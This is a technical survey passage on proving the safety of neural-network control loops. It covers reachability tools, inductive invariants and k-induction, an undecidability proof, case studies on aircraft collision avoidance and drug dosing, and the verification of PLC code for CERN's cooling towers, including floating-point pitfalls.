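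Carrying formulas through the whole graph takes a lot of computation, so CLIPPER first computes a box for each cycle and checks the requirement. If the check fails in a cycle, CLIPPER recomputes only that cycle's bounds, using formulas that reach back to the initial state. This step still uses the boxes to limit the inputs over which the lines for each neuron and plant function have to hold.

### CLIPPER's results

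Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from nine of the 2025 competition's benchmarks, using a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. For each benchmark they replaced the continuous plant with step-by-step updates, the same simplification as in the example of the car. Four of the twelve requirements are false in this version. The table gives the time in seconds to prove each of the other eight.

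| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | no proof | 12 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no proof | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | no proof | no proof | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | no proof | 20 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard training | 865 | 265 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
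| Navigation, robust training | 106 | 7.4 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |

CLIPPER completed six proofs and CORA five. The paper's main comparison is ten problems to eight, because it also counts problems where the requirement is false but the tool computed enclosures. CLIPPER improves most clearly on OvertPoly, whose grid method it adopts. OvertPoly accepts only ReLU networks and took about 800 times as long as CLIPPER on the cart with the rotating weight.

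The comparison with the competition tools is less certain. In the competition, CORA proved the original quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved all of these problems except docking. Akinwande and colleagues had to change CROWN-Reach's source code because it had no mode for step-by-step plants. They checked each tool's settings against those its developers used in the competition, but settings that suit a continuous plant may not suit the modified tool. The simplification also changes some verdicts. For example, the single pendulum meets its requirement in the competition's sampled loop but violates it in the simplified one.

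CLIPPER takes extra time on the unicycle and the navigation robot because it stores the states of each cycle in a box. These vehicles turn, and a box with fixed sides fits a rotated set badly, so CLIPPER makes more cuts to compensate. CORA's sets can turn with the vehicle.

With 96 pieces, cuts in the middle of a run reduced the volume of the final enclosure by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control, compared with cutting only the initial set. They also increased the computation time by 15 to 25 per cent.

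The experiments did not test neuron splits, because CLIPPER never used one. The networks were small, with at most 512 neurons, and most of the error came from the plant. The largest network in a completed proof was the unicycle's, with 500 neurons in one layer. In the first pass over the boxes, only seven of those neurons could switch between active and inactive, so splitting them would have helped little.

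Akinwande and colleagues tested a larger network on the car that brakes for an obstacle using camera images. An earlier method had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells of starting states undecided. Some of these cells need no analysis of the network, because drag stops the car in time even if the controller never brakes. This argument and the network analysis together settled 1,116 cells and left 2,752 undecided. The researchers expect that CLIPPER will have to split neurons to settle the rest. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Their other procedure for camera-based braking left no cell undecided on what appears to be the same task, but used far more computing time.

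## Proofs that hold for any number of cycles

Computing enclosures cycle by cycle proves safety for a drive of any length only if some cycle adds no new states, and ReachECO checks for this. With an ordinary network, the enclosures usually keep widening, and the analysis has to stop after covering a few seconds of driving. An engineer can instead propose a set of states that the loop never leaves and verify it by examining a single cycle.

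### A set the loop cannot leave

An inductive invariant is a set J of states that meets three conditions. With I for the initial states, P for the safe states and W for the possible disturbances, they are

if s is in I, then s is in J

if s is in J and w is in W, then f(s, N(s), w) is in J

if s is in J, then s is in P

The loop starts in J, each cycle keeps it there, and J contains no dangerous state, so the proof holds for any number of cycles.

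The safety property itself is rarely inductive. For the car, suppose J contains every state with d > 0. The state d = 0.1, v = −5 is in J, and the next gap is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 m. The car never reaches this state from I, but the second condition applies to every state in J, reachable or not. The invariant therefore has to exclude states that combine a small gap with a high closing speed.

Separate ranges for d and v cannot do this. If the range for v includes negative values, the state with the smallest gap and lowest relative speed leaves the box in the next cycle. If it includes positive values, the state with the largest gap and highest relative speed leaves. The only inductive box is the single state d = 20, v = 0.

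For the hand-written controller, the following condition works:

(d − 20 + v)² + v² ≤ 148

Substituting the update equations into the left side, E, shows that every cycle multiplies E by exactly 0.905, so E never grows. Its maximum over I is 148, reached when the gap is 10 m and the follower closes in at 2 m/s. The states that satisfy the inequality form a tilted ellipse in which the smallest gap is 20 − √296, or about 2.8 m, so the cars never collide, however long they drive. This bound is almost 7 m lower than it needs to be, since the real gap never falls below 9.6 m, but the ellipse has a short formula that covers all cycles.

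Every safe loop has at least one inductive invariant, because the set R of reachable states meets all three conditions. The difficulty is finding one simple enough to write down and check.

### Induction over several cycles

With k-induction, the prover keeps the original property and looks at more cycles at once. Let T(s, s') mean that the loop can move from s to s' in one cycle. The proof consists of a base case and a step:

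I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⟹ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⟹ P(sₖ)

The base case shows that the first k states of every run are safe. The inductive step shows that any k consecutive safe states are followed by another safe state. For k = 1, this is ordinary induction. A larger k makes the step easier to satisfy, since a violation makes it fail only if k consecutive safe states can come right before it.

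For the car and the property d > 0, the induction step first holds when k is about 77. The counterexample for smaller values starts with almost no gap and the cars separating at about 600 m/s. The gap grows to about 400 m, then closes, reaching zero after 7.6 seconds. No car can do this, but the condition d > 0 does not exclude it. If the engineer has separately proved that the relative speed stays below 20 m/s, a k of about a dozen is enough. With a network in the loop, the solver needs a copy of the network for each of the k cycles, whereas checking the ellipse needs only one.

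### The distance travelled in the invariant

The ellipse is no longer inductive if the network has the weight of −0.001 on the distance travelled, p. At a gap of 20.9 m and a relative speed of −9 m/s, E is 146.6. Its next value is 132.7 if p = 0. If p = 10,000 m, the network adds −10 m/s² to the command, and the next value is 167, which is outside the ellipse.

The invariant therefore has to limit p as well. If the car resets its distance counter every kilometre, this condition is inductive:

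(d − 20 + v)² + v² ≤ 148 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1,000

At the edge of the ellipse, the original controller reduces √E from 12.17 to 11.57 in one cycle. The term −0.001p is now between −1 and 0 m/s² and can add at most 0.15 to √E, so the state stays inside the ellipse. The counter cannot fall below zero because v stays below 12.2 m/s in the ellipse, so the follower always moves forward.

A range for p is enough here, as it was when the prover freed p. Without the reset, no inductive invariant exists, because the cars collide after 10,040 m.

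### Why no algorithm can settle every loop

Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no tool can find, for every loop, either an invariant or a collision. Reachability is undecidable even if the plant only stores the command as its next state and the network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

The proof makes the network run a program for a two-counter machine. The program has numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. A line can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually stops.

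The loop's state consists of the counters c₀ and c₁ and the current line number n. In each cycle, the network carries out one line. For line j, a few neurons compute

h = ReLU(n − j + 1)

a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1))

For whole numbers n, a is 1 if n = j and 0 otherwise. For example, with j = 4, h is 0, 1 and 2 for n = 3, 4 and 5, so a is 0, 1 and 0.

If line j adds one to c₀, the new values are c₀ + a and n + a. If it subtracts one, the new counter is ReLU(c₀ − a). For a jump, ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if line j is current and c₀ is zero, and the network uses this value to change the line number. The neurons for all lines run in parallel. Those for inactive lines copy their inputs, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies. The loop reaches the line "stop" exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could verify every loop could also decide whether any given program stops.

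A longer program needs more neurons but no more layers. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs may grow.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that always finishes with the right answer. It does not prevent proofs for particular loops, such as the one with the ellipse, or affect questions about a fixed number of cycles. The construction also needs counters that can grow without limit. A controller that stores every variable in 16 bits has finitely many states, so exhaustive search could in principle settle its safety, though this is rarely practical.

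If the plant is piecewise linear, as in simple models of car following, a search through longer and longer runs eventually finds any collision that exists, but it never finishes if the loop is safe. It follows that some safe loops have no invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities. If they all had one, a second search could try every such set of inequalities in turn, and one of the two searches would always finish.

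### k-induction for learned policies

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to networks trained by reinforcement learning. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, builds the formulas and passes them to Marabou, an existing neural network verifier. whiRL 2.0 alternates between searching for a violation from the initial states and attempting the induction step, and increases k if neither succeeds.

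One of their examples is Aurora, a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Every cycle, it receives three measurements from each of the last ten cycles: how the delay is changing, how long the delay is compared with the shortest so far, and the ratio of data sent to data arriving. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. Aurora has one hidden layer of 48 neurons.

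Amir and colleagues wanted to prove that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions remain excellent. This is a liveness property, for which the induction takes a slightly different form. If G is the set of states in which the network raises the rate, the solver must show that no states satisfy

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

Then the network can never go k cycles in a row without raising the rate. The proof succeeded at k = 2 within a few seconds. The corresponding property for poor conditions, in which the computer sends at least twice as much data as arrives, needed k = 5 and about four and a half hours. Two consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, which left the solver with fewer free values.

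The model leaves out the rest of the internet, including other senders and router queues, and instead lets the new measurements take any values within the stated ranges. The proof therefore covers any behaviour of the internet that keeps the measurements within those ranges.

For DeepRM, a network that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, the user also had the tool ignore some of the network's own inputs, those for how much of each resource was in use, and let them take any value from 0 to 1. Within seconds the tool proved that, if the queue holds five identical jobs, the network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting, even when no resources are free. An earlier version of the tool had found single examples of this fault, and the new proof covers every such case. If ignoring the inputs had produced a spurious violation, the tool would have gone back to the full query.

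The tool can also find bounds by binary search, once the user chooses the form of the bound. Aurora sometimes slows down under excellent conditions, and the search found a limit on how strongly it can do so. Such a bound needs no induction, because the query behind it covers a single evaluation of the network for all inputs in the range.

Amir and colleagues also retrained Aurora several times and compared the bounds for each version. All had about the same average reward, but some reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements and others to the absolute size of the measurements. These versions could behave very differently in conditions that did not occur in training.

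### Separating the network from the plant

The induction step combines the network with the plant's equations, and few tools can handle both. General SMT solvers are too slow for large networks, while most network verifiers do not accept a condition such as x' = x + 0.1u, which contains both an input and an output of the network. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the step by means of an intermediate condition B, which they call a bridge:

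s in J and u = N(s) ⟹ B(s, u)

B(s, u) and s' = f(s, u, w) ⟹ s' in J

A network verifier handles the first line and an SMT solver the second. The solver never receives the network's weights.

The bridge has to describe the state as well as the command. Within the car's ellipse, the hand-written controller's commands lie between −8.6 and 8.6 m/s². At a gap of 20.9 m and a relative speed of −9 m/s, it brakes at 8.55 m/s². A bridge that gave only the overall range would also allow the car to accelerate at 8.6 m/s² in that state, which would take it out of the ellipse.

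Zhou and Tripakis build B as a list of regions, each with its own range of commands. The algorithm starts with J as the only region. The network verifier bounds the commands, and the solver checks whether all of them keep the next state in J. If some do not, the algorithm cuts the region at its midpoints and repeats both steps for each piece. If every command in a region's range leads out of J, the algorithm reports that J is not inductive.

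In their experiments, a network steers an object in a plane by setting its horizontal and vertical speeds, and J is a rectangle. In a second version, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. The table shows times in seconds for the undivided formula, which they gave to the SMT solver Z3, and for the divided one.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Undivided | Divided | Undivided, unknown factor | Divided, unknown factor |
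|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.5 | 3,002 | 0.4 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 | over 3,600 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.9 | over 3,600 | 5.2 |

The divided method gave an answer for all 18 networks tested. For one network, with 128 neurons per layer, the answer was that the rectangle is not inductive. That loop may still be safe, but proving it would require a different J.

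This proof keeps both plant variables but leaves out the exact way the command depends on the state within each region. It uses the verifier's range instead, which is safe because that range contains every command the network can give in the region.

The engineer still has to supply J, and the implementation accepts only boxes and unions of boxes. A single box worked in these experiments because the network sets the speed directly and can turn the object back at the edge. The car's network controls only the acceleration, so the gap keeps shrinking for a while even under full braking.

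*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents an automatic search for invariants in loops with continuous feedback. It uses boxes and slanted boxes, and stresses that the bounds on the network must preserve its stabilising effect. For the car in this example, the slanted box |d − 20 + v| ≤ r and |v| ≤ r is inductive for every r. But r must be at least 12 for the box to include all of I, and the box then has a corner where the gap is −4 m. The ellipse succeeds because it excludes that corner.

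### From a safe envelope to a specification for the network

Control engineers often know which commands are safe in a given state, even if they cannot predict which one a network will choose. A control envelope lists all the permitted commands for each state. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduce VerSAILLE, which turns a safety proof for an envelope into a specification for a network. The engineer proves the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations.

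Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the method with a very simple car. Let x be its distance from a wall. The controller sets the car's velocity y directly, with negative values towards the wall, and does so at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits every y with x + Ty > 0, and the prover shows that x > 0 is then an invariant. The network's specification is

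x > 0 ⟹ x + T·N(x) > 0

Teuber and colleagues prove that if no state in the invariant violates the specification, the loop with the network is safe for unlimited time. This condition concerns a single evaluation of the network.

For a car that controls its acceleration, the envelope has to account for the braking distance. If the follower can brake at 8 m/s², a suitable invariant is that d is positive and, when the follower is closing in, v² < 16d. A follower that is 5 m behind and closing in at 15 m/s violates this invariant, because 15² = 225 is more than 16 × 5 = 80. The network's commands have to maintain the invariant until the next cycle.

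The specification covers all states in the envelope's invariant, including many that the loop never reaches. For example, at a gap of 90 m and a closing speed of 37.5 m/s, the hand-written controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s². In the next cycle, the follower needs 86.7 m to match the lead car's speed but has only 86.25 m. The controller therefore violates the specification, although it is safe from every state in I. VerSAILLE lets the engineer limit the claim to the ranges on which the network was trained, which can exclude such cases.

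Squared speeds cause another problem, because standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, encloses the curves from these squared terms between straight pieces and divides the inputs into regions, so that the verifier analyses each region only once. If the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic checks it against the original curves. A ReLU network computes a single linear function near the violation, so this check involves the network's few inputs but not its neurons. In the aircraft example below, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas a simpler way of dividing the problem could have produced up to 39 trillion.

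On networks for car following, Mosaic took 47 to 300 seconds to prove safety or list all violations. A harder test used a version of the vertical collision-avoidance system with 270 neurons per network. The test covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 ft above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible collision. As in the VerticalCAS benchmark, each previous advisory has its own network. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" met the specification, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks that Teuber and colleagues tested violated it. Listing the violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network has the pilot climb and then descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

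The two successful proofs do not show that the whole system is safe, because the next advisory can activate one of the six faulty networks. The analysis also found violations for the two networks in those proofs when the intruder was climbing or descending.

In this approach, the network query leaves out the plant and the loop's history because the envelope's proof already covers both. The query is repeated for each value of the stored advisory, so it can fix that value each time. An input that the envelope does not use, such as the distance p, must be allowed to take every value in its range. A network with the weight of −0.001 therefore fails the specification if p is unbounded.

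Prebet and colleagues apply VerSAILLE to a car that shares a single motorway lane with another car. The other car may change its speed, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power may vary within limits. They describe all the unsafe behaviour of two trained networks and attribute much of it to the training simulator, which did not match the written specification.

The envelope proof is the main obstacle to using the method more widely. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a drone whose motion was too complex for tools that verify behavior over unlimited time, so the researchers replaced the intended property with two simpler ones. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider plants whose model includes a neural network, and approximate the largest set of states in which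 some choice of commands can keep the plant safe forever. An engineer without a hand-proved envelope could start from such a set.

### Drug doses

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, use a similar division for a network that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too high a concentration can damage the kidneys. Every 12 hours the network receives the drug's concentration c in the blood and the patient's temperature, white-cell count, age and weight. The invariant is that c stays at or below a limit C. The condition on the network is

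c ≤ C ⟹ c + (the peak that the new dose adds) ≤ C

This is sufficient because the doses are far enough apart that each passes its peak before the next, and from then on the earlier doses' contribution only falls. Marabou checks the condition on the network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the induction over the number of doses.

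Temperature and white-cell count change during treatment and affect the dose, but they do not appear in the equation for the concentration. The Rocq theorem fixes them at their initial values, so on its own it would cover only patients whose temperature and cell count never change. But the Marabou query covers every temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C and every cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The same induction step therefore works even if these values are different at every dose, as long as they stay within those ranges.

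The patient's rates of absorbing and eliminating the drug are constants in the query, so a new patient may need a new run of the verifier. The proof also has a small gap near the limit. When c is within 1 per cent of C, the network only has to keep the dose below a small threshold, but the proof treats such a dose as zero. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

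### Rounding what the network receives

Another way to avoid analysing a network's neurons is to restrict it to finitely many inputs and run it on each. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, do this for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. It has 45 networks, one for each pairing of the previous advisory (five options) with the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values).

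Before a network runs, the modified system rounds the relative position to steps of 500 ft, the speeds to 100 ft/s and the heading to 1.5 degrees. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. It divides them into 1.27 million groups and, for each group, computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, keeps only the states in which they would have given that advisory, and then goes back another second.

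If the search traces back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found an encounter that begins outside the system's range and ends in a collision. If the search runs out of earlier states for every group, the rounded system is safe for encounters of any length.

The search found collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, and the aircraft also collided under the original system. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

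These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once. Random simulation under the same assumptions found few of them. On average, 17 of every 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in a collision when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were still converging vertically. In 150 million simulations with vertical convergence, the aircraft using the system was flying at 343 ft/s or slower in every collision. The backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 ft/s.

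Bak and Tran then limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and used finer steps for position and speed. The search examined 3.7 million groups in 32 minutes and found no collision.

The model leaves out the aircraft's absolute positions and headings by placing the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. Symmetry allows this because the advisories depend only on relative positions and directions. The model keeps the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, since these determine which network runs. Rounding merges states only in the network's input, and the aircraft's motion is still calculated from exact positions.

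The proof for fast aircraft applies only to the system with rounding. The original network may give a different advisory between two rounded points, and the search does not limit that difference. To use the proof, an engineer has to build the same rounding into the aircraft's controller. The controllers made of lookup tables already contain it as their thresholds. Bak's *CAREER* outlines a project that has continued this work since 2023 for networks with few inputs.

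A finite model can also cover the original network if it uses ranges of commands instead of rounding. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) divide the states of a taxiing aircraft into cells and compute every cell the aircraft could enter next. The resulting graph is finite, so a search through it ends, and its result holds for unlimited time. However, each step adds error, and earlier studies of the same aircraft found that more frequent commands reduce the area that can be proved safe. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid short cycles by treating the commands as continuous. Their proof therefore does not cover a digital controller that holds each command until the next cycle, and neither do the immrax proofs.

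## Checking the code that runs on an industrial controller

The aircraft controller in the last example rounded its inputs on purpose, and the proof covered that rounding. Every processor also rounds its results, because it stores numbers with limited precision. Most of the proofs so far leave this out and treat the network as a function over exact numbers. An engineer can instead directly verify the program that runs in the factory, which computes the function approximately and also contains timers, alarms and other code.

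### A network for CERN's cooling towers

In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked the code of a neural network written for a Siemens programmable logic controller (PLC). As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. The network is meant for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.

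Hot water enters a tower at the top and air enters at the bottom. The cooled water collects in a basin that several towers share. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the water downwards while a fan drives the air. In showering mode, the fan is off and the air rises by itself. In bypass mode, the water is not sprayed. The controller chooses the mode and the fan speed. It has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits and use as little energy as possible.

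The network imitates a model predictive controller. At every sampling instant, such a controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible commands, finds the plan that minimizes its objective within the limits, and applies the first step. *Model Predictive Control of Induced Draft Cooling Towers* (2022) describes one for these towers. That controller has to solve a mixed-integer program because the modes are either-or choices. Solving it takes more memory and computing power than a PLC can easily provide, whereas a small network needs only multiplications, additions and comparisons.

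In *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) list the network's inputs as the supply temperature, the outlet temperature and the wet-bulb temperature, which limits how far evaporation can cool the water. The preliminary version that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues verified has four hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons. It outputs a fan speed and a score for each mode. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

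In the PLC program, each layer is a pair of nested loops. For every neuron, the program adds up the weighted inputs in a variable called `temp`, adds a constant, replaces a negative result with zero, and resets `temp`. If the PLC stores `temp` between cycles, it counts as state. The program reads `temp` before writing it, so it is not a dead variable. Its value is always zero at the start of a cycle, and the proof must use that fact. If the prover let `temp` start at any value, that value would be added to the first neuron's sum.

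### Six properties and four methods

Two of the six properties are that the controller can select every mode and that its fan speed can fall in each of four ranges. To check the first, an assertion for each mode states that the network never selects it. A counterexample shows that the mode can be reached, because it gives temperatures at which the network selects it. Similar assertions cover the four ranges of fan speed. The other four properties are that the fan runs at 60 to 100 per cent in ventilation mode, that higher temperatures do not end ventilation, that no softmax output is negative (which would indicate an overflow), and that a small change in temperature does not change the mode.

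Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared three provers. The neural network verifier nnenum analyses ReLU networks, and Z3 is a general SMT solver. PLCverif reads the PLC program itself and passes it to CBMC, a model checker that unrolls the program's loops a fixed number of times. The table gives the time in seconds, and its first two rows are averages over three modes and four speed ranges.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
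|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode never selected | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | yes |
| Speed range never used | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | yes |
| Fan speed in ventilation | 2,469 | 1,049 | not possible | yes |
| Higher temperatures | 144 | 727 | under 1 | yes |
| Softmax not negative | 11 | not possible | not possible | no |
| Small changes | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | yes |

The fourth method was to test every combination of inputs. The temperatures came in steps of a tenth of a degree within limited ranges, which gave 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Checking every property on all of them took 288 seconds, while the model checker PLCverif needed nearly 13 hours in total for the same grid. Enumeration would quickly lose this advantage with more inputs. A fourth input with 100 values would extend the tests to eight hours, and a fifth of the same size would extend them to 33 days.

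Although nnenum was fast, the researchers had to copy the weights out of the PLC code by hand, drop the softmax function and, because nnenum accepts only one output, split the network in two. It therefore could not check the property about fan speed in ventilation mode, which involves both outputs. (Yet the paper credits nnenum with a counterexample to that property, so either the text or the table is wrong.) Two other network verifiers, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN, did not work because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

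PLCverif was the only method that could express all six properties and the only one that used the PLC's own number types; the tests ran in Python. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif until it becomes too slow, switching to a network verifier at that point, and replaying the results in a simulator. A replay can expose a false alarm but cannot confirm a proof, because a proof covers far more inputs than anyone can replay.

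The only property that held was that softmax outputs are never negative. The Siemens simulator reproduced the fan-speed fault, so the fault was real. The counterexample for small changes is less worrying. If a network can select two modes, some path of small temperature steps leads from one to the other, and the mode has to change at one of those steps. Any useful network therefore fails this property, and the counterexamples mainly show where the borders between modes lie.

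The assertions also need checking. As printed in the paper, the one for fan speed in ventilation is missing a "not", so any normal state would violate it. It also gives ventilation the code 0 and measures speed from 0 to 1, while other assertions seem to use the code 2 and a scale from 0 to 100. The printed versions may differ from the ones that ran, which are in the public code package *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023).

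### The network, the program around it and the plant

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static properties, which relate a network's inputs to its outputs, from properties of the feedback loop. It classes all the cooling tower properties as static. This includes the comparison with the previous mode, for which the program stores one value between cycles, because the property compares the network's outputs for two freely chosen sets of inputs.

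Some requirements concern the program around the network. For instance, the engineer could add a line that raises any fan speed below 60 per cent to 60 in ventilation mode and lowers any speed above 100 to 100. The fan-speed property would then hold for any network, so a prover could let the network's outputs take any value and finish almost at once, without analysing the network itself. However, the limit would not improve the network's choice of mode.

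The controller is meant to keep the water within its temperature limits, which is a property of the closed loop. The study leaves verifying this property to future work. PLCverif let the three temperatures take any values in their ranges in every cycle, so the outlet water could warm by several degrees from one cycle to the next whatever the fan did. A closed-loop proof would need equations for how the water temperature responds to the mode and the fan speed. The outlet temperature would then become a state variable, and the weather would remain a disturbance.

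Fink and colleagues conclude that model checking does not suit deep networks or networks with many inputs, because the state spaces are extremely large and floating-point calculations take a lot of computation to analyse. They still see value in checking the final code, because this can reveal errors introduced when someone translates a network for the PLC. They also note that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not consider neural networks for safety functions.

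### Whether the towers use the network

The network had not yet been deployed when Fink and Fernández Adiego presented the project, according to their slides. The title slide is dated July 2023, but the slides list a paper accepted for a 2024 conference, so they probably date from somewhat later.

According to a 2023 poster by CERN engineers, the towers have run a different energy-saving controller since 2020. It runs the fans at more even speeds, for example three at 70 per cent instead of two at full speed and one at half. A fan's power grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so this halves the electricity use. *Energy Efficient Cooling Infrastructure for CERN Accelerators* (2024) gives the towers' controller as an example of an algorithm based mostly on classical control.

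Later CERN documents do not mention deploying the network either. In *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*, Schofield (2025) reports that classical controllers still dominate there and describes recent experience with a model predictive controller in an air-conditioning system. Fernández Adiego's 2025 talk, *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*, places neural networks in "future control systems".

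In *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems*, Hovaldt Højrup (2026) trained networks to imitate a model predictive controller for the air conditioning of another CERN facility. The best network, a transformer, chose the same mode as the original controller with 94 per cent accuracy, averaged over the modes. It ran about 460 times as fast and kept the temperatures within bounds for a simulated week. The simulation tested only that week's conditions, and the transformer's attention mechanism would make a proof harder than for the cooling towers.

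### When rounding reverses a comparison

Single precision, a common format for decimal values on a PLC, has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly but not 2²⁴ + 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Suppose a network's score for showering is 0.5 and its score for ventilation is a large number, plus 1, minus the same large number. In exact arithmetic, the ventilation score is 1, so the network selects ventilation. If the large number is big enough, a single-precision program that adds from left to right loses the 1 to rounding, gets 0, and selects showering. If the program subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1 and selects ventilation. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the code. A proof about the code has to use the same precision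 and order of additions as the PLC.

Temperature controllers rarely handle such large numbers. If a neuron adds eight products whose absolute values add up to 100, single-precision rounding changes the sum by at most about 0.00005. This error matters only where two scores are almost equal or a property barely holds. The engineer can allow for it in the proof by requiring a small margin or by adding a disturbance to the network's output.

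Rounding does more damage when it affects state. The distance p that the car has travelled grows by 2 m per cycle. Above 2²⁵, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 4 apart, so when p reaches 33,554,432 m, adding 2 and rounding gives the same number. p therefore stops growing after about 19 days of driving, although it grows forever in the exact model.

The softmax check in the cooling tower study could also miss an overflow. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an exponential that is too large becomes infinity. Softmax then divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number". Testing whether this value is negative returns false, so the assertion would pass even though the probability is meaningless. In single precision, this happens if a score exceeds about 88.7, unless the program first subtracts the largest score from all of them. Proving that the scores stay below that limit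 would be safer.

Verifiers for ordinary software can model floating-point numbers exactly, but they perform poorly on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for 912 verification tasks. The table shows the results for CBMC and for ESBMC, a model checker based on SMT solvers, both in their default settings.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
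|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |

All of CBMC's wrong answers were false alarms. Adding models of mathematical functions from a standard library reduced them to 25, but ESBMC produced three false alarms with the same models. A third tool, PeSCo, reported up to 27 unsafe programs as safe, which is a more dangerous mistake.

### Proofs for every scan cycle

CBMC checks a fixed number of cycles, which was enough for the cooling tower network. The network has no memory and its inputs are unconstrained, so a proof for one cycle holds for all of them. A program with timers or stored outputs can first fail after many cycles, so its proof has to cover every cycle.

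ESBMC-PLC+, a 2026 tool by Dantas and colleagues, provides such proofs by k-induction. Its model takes new inputs in each cycle and stores the outputs along with the timers and counters, because a real PLC keeps an output's value until the program changes it.

An earlier version of ESBMC-PLC+ left the timer and the button detector, which both store values, out of its model of a traffic-light program. Their outputs were therefore always false, and the orange light never came on in the model. Every safety property held trivially because the behaviour that needed checking never occurred. The current version tracks both components and proved three properties of the program in 37 milliseconds.

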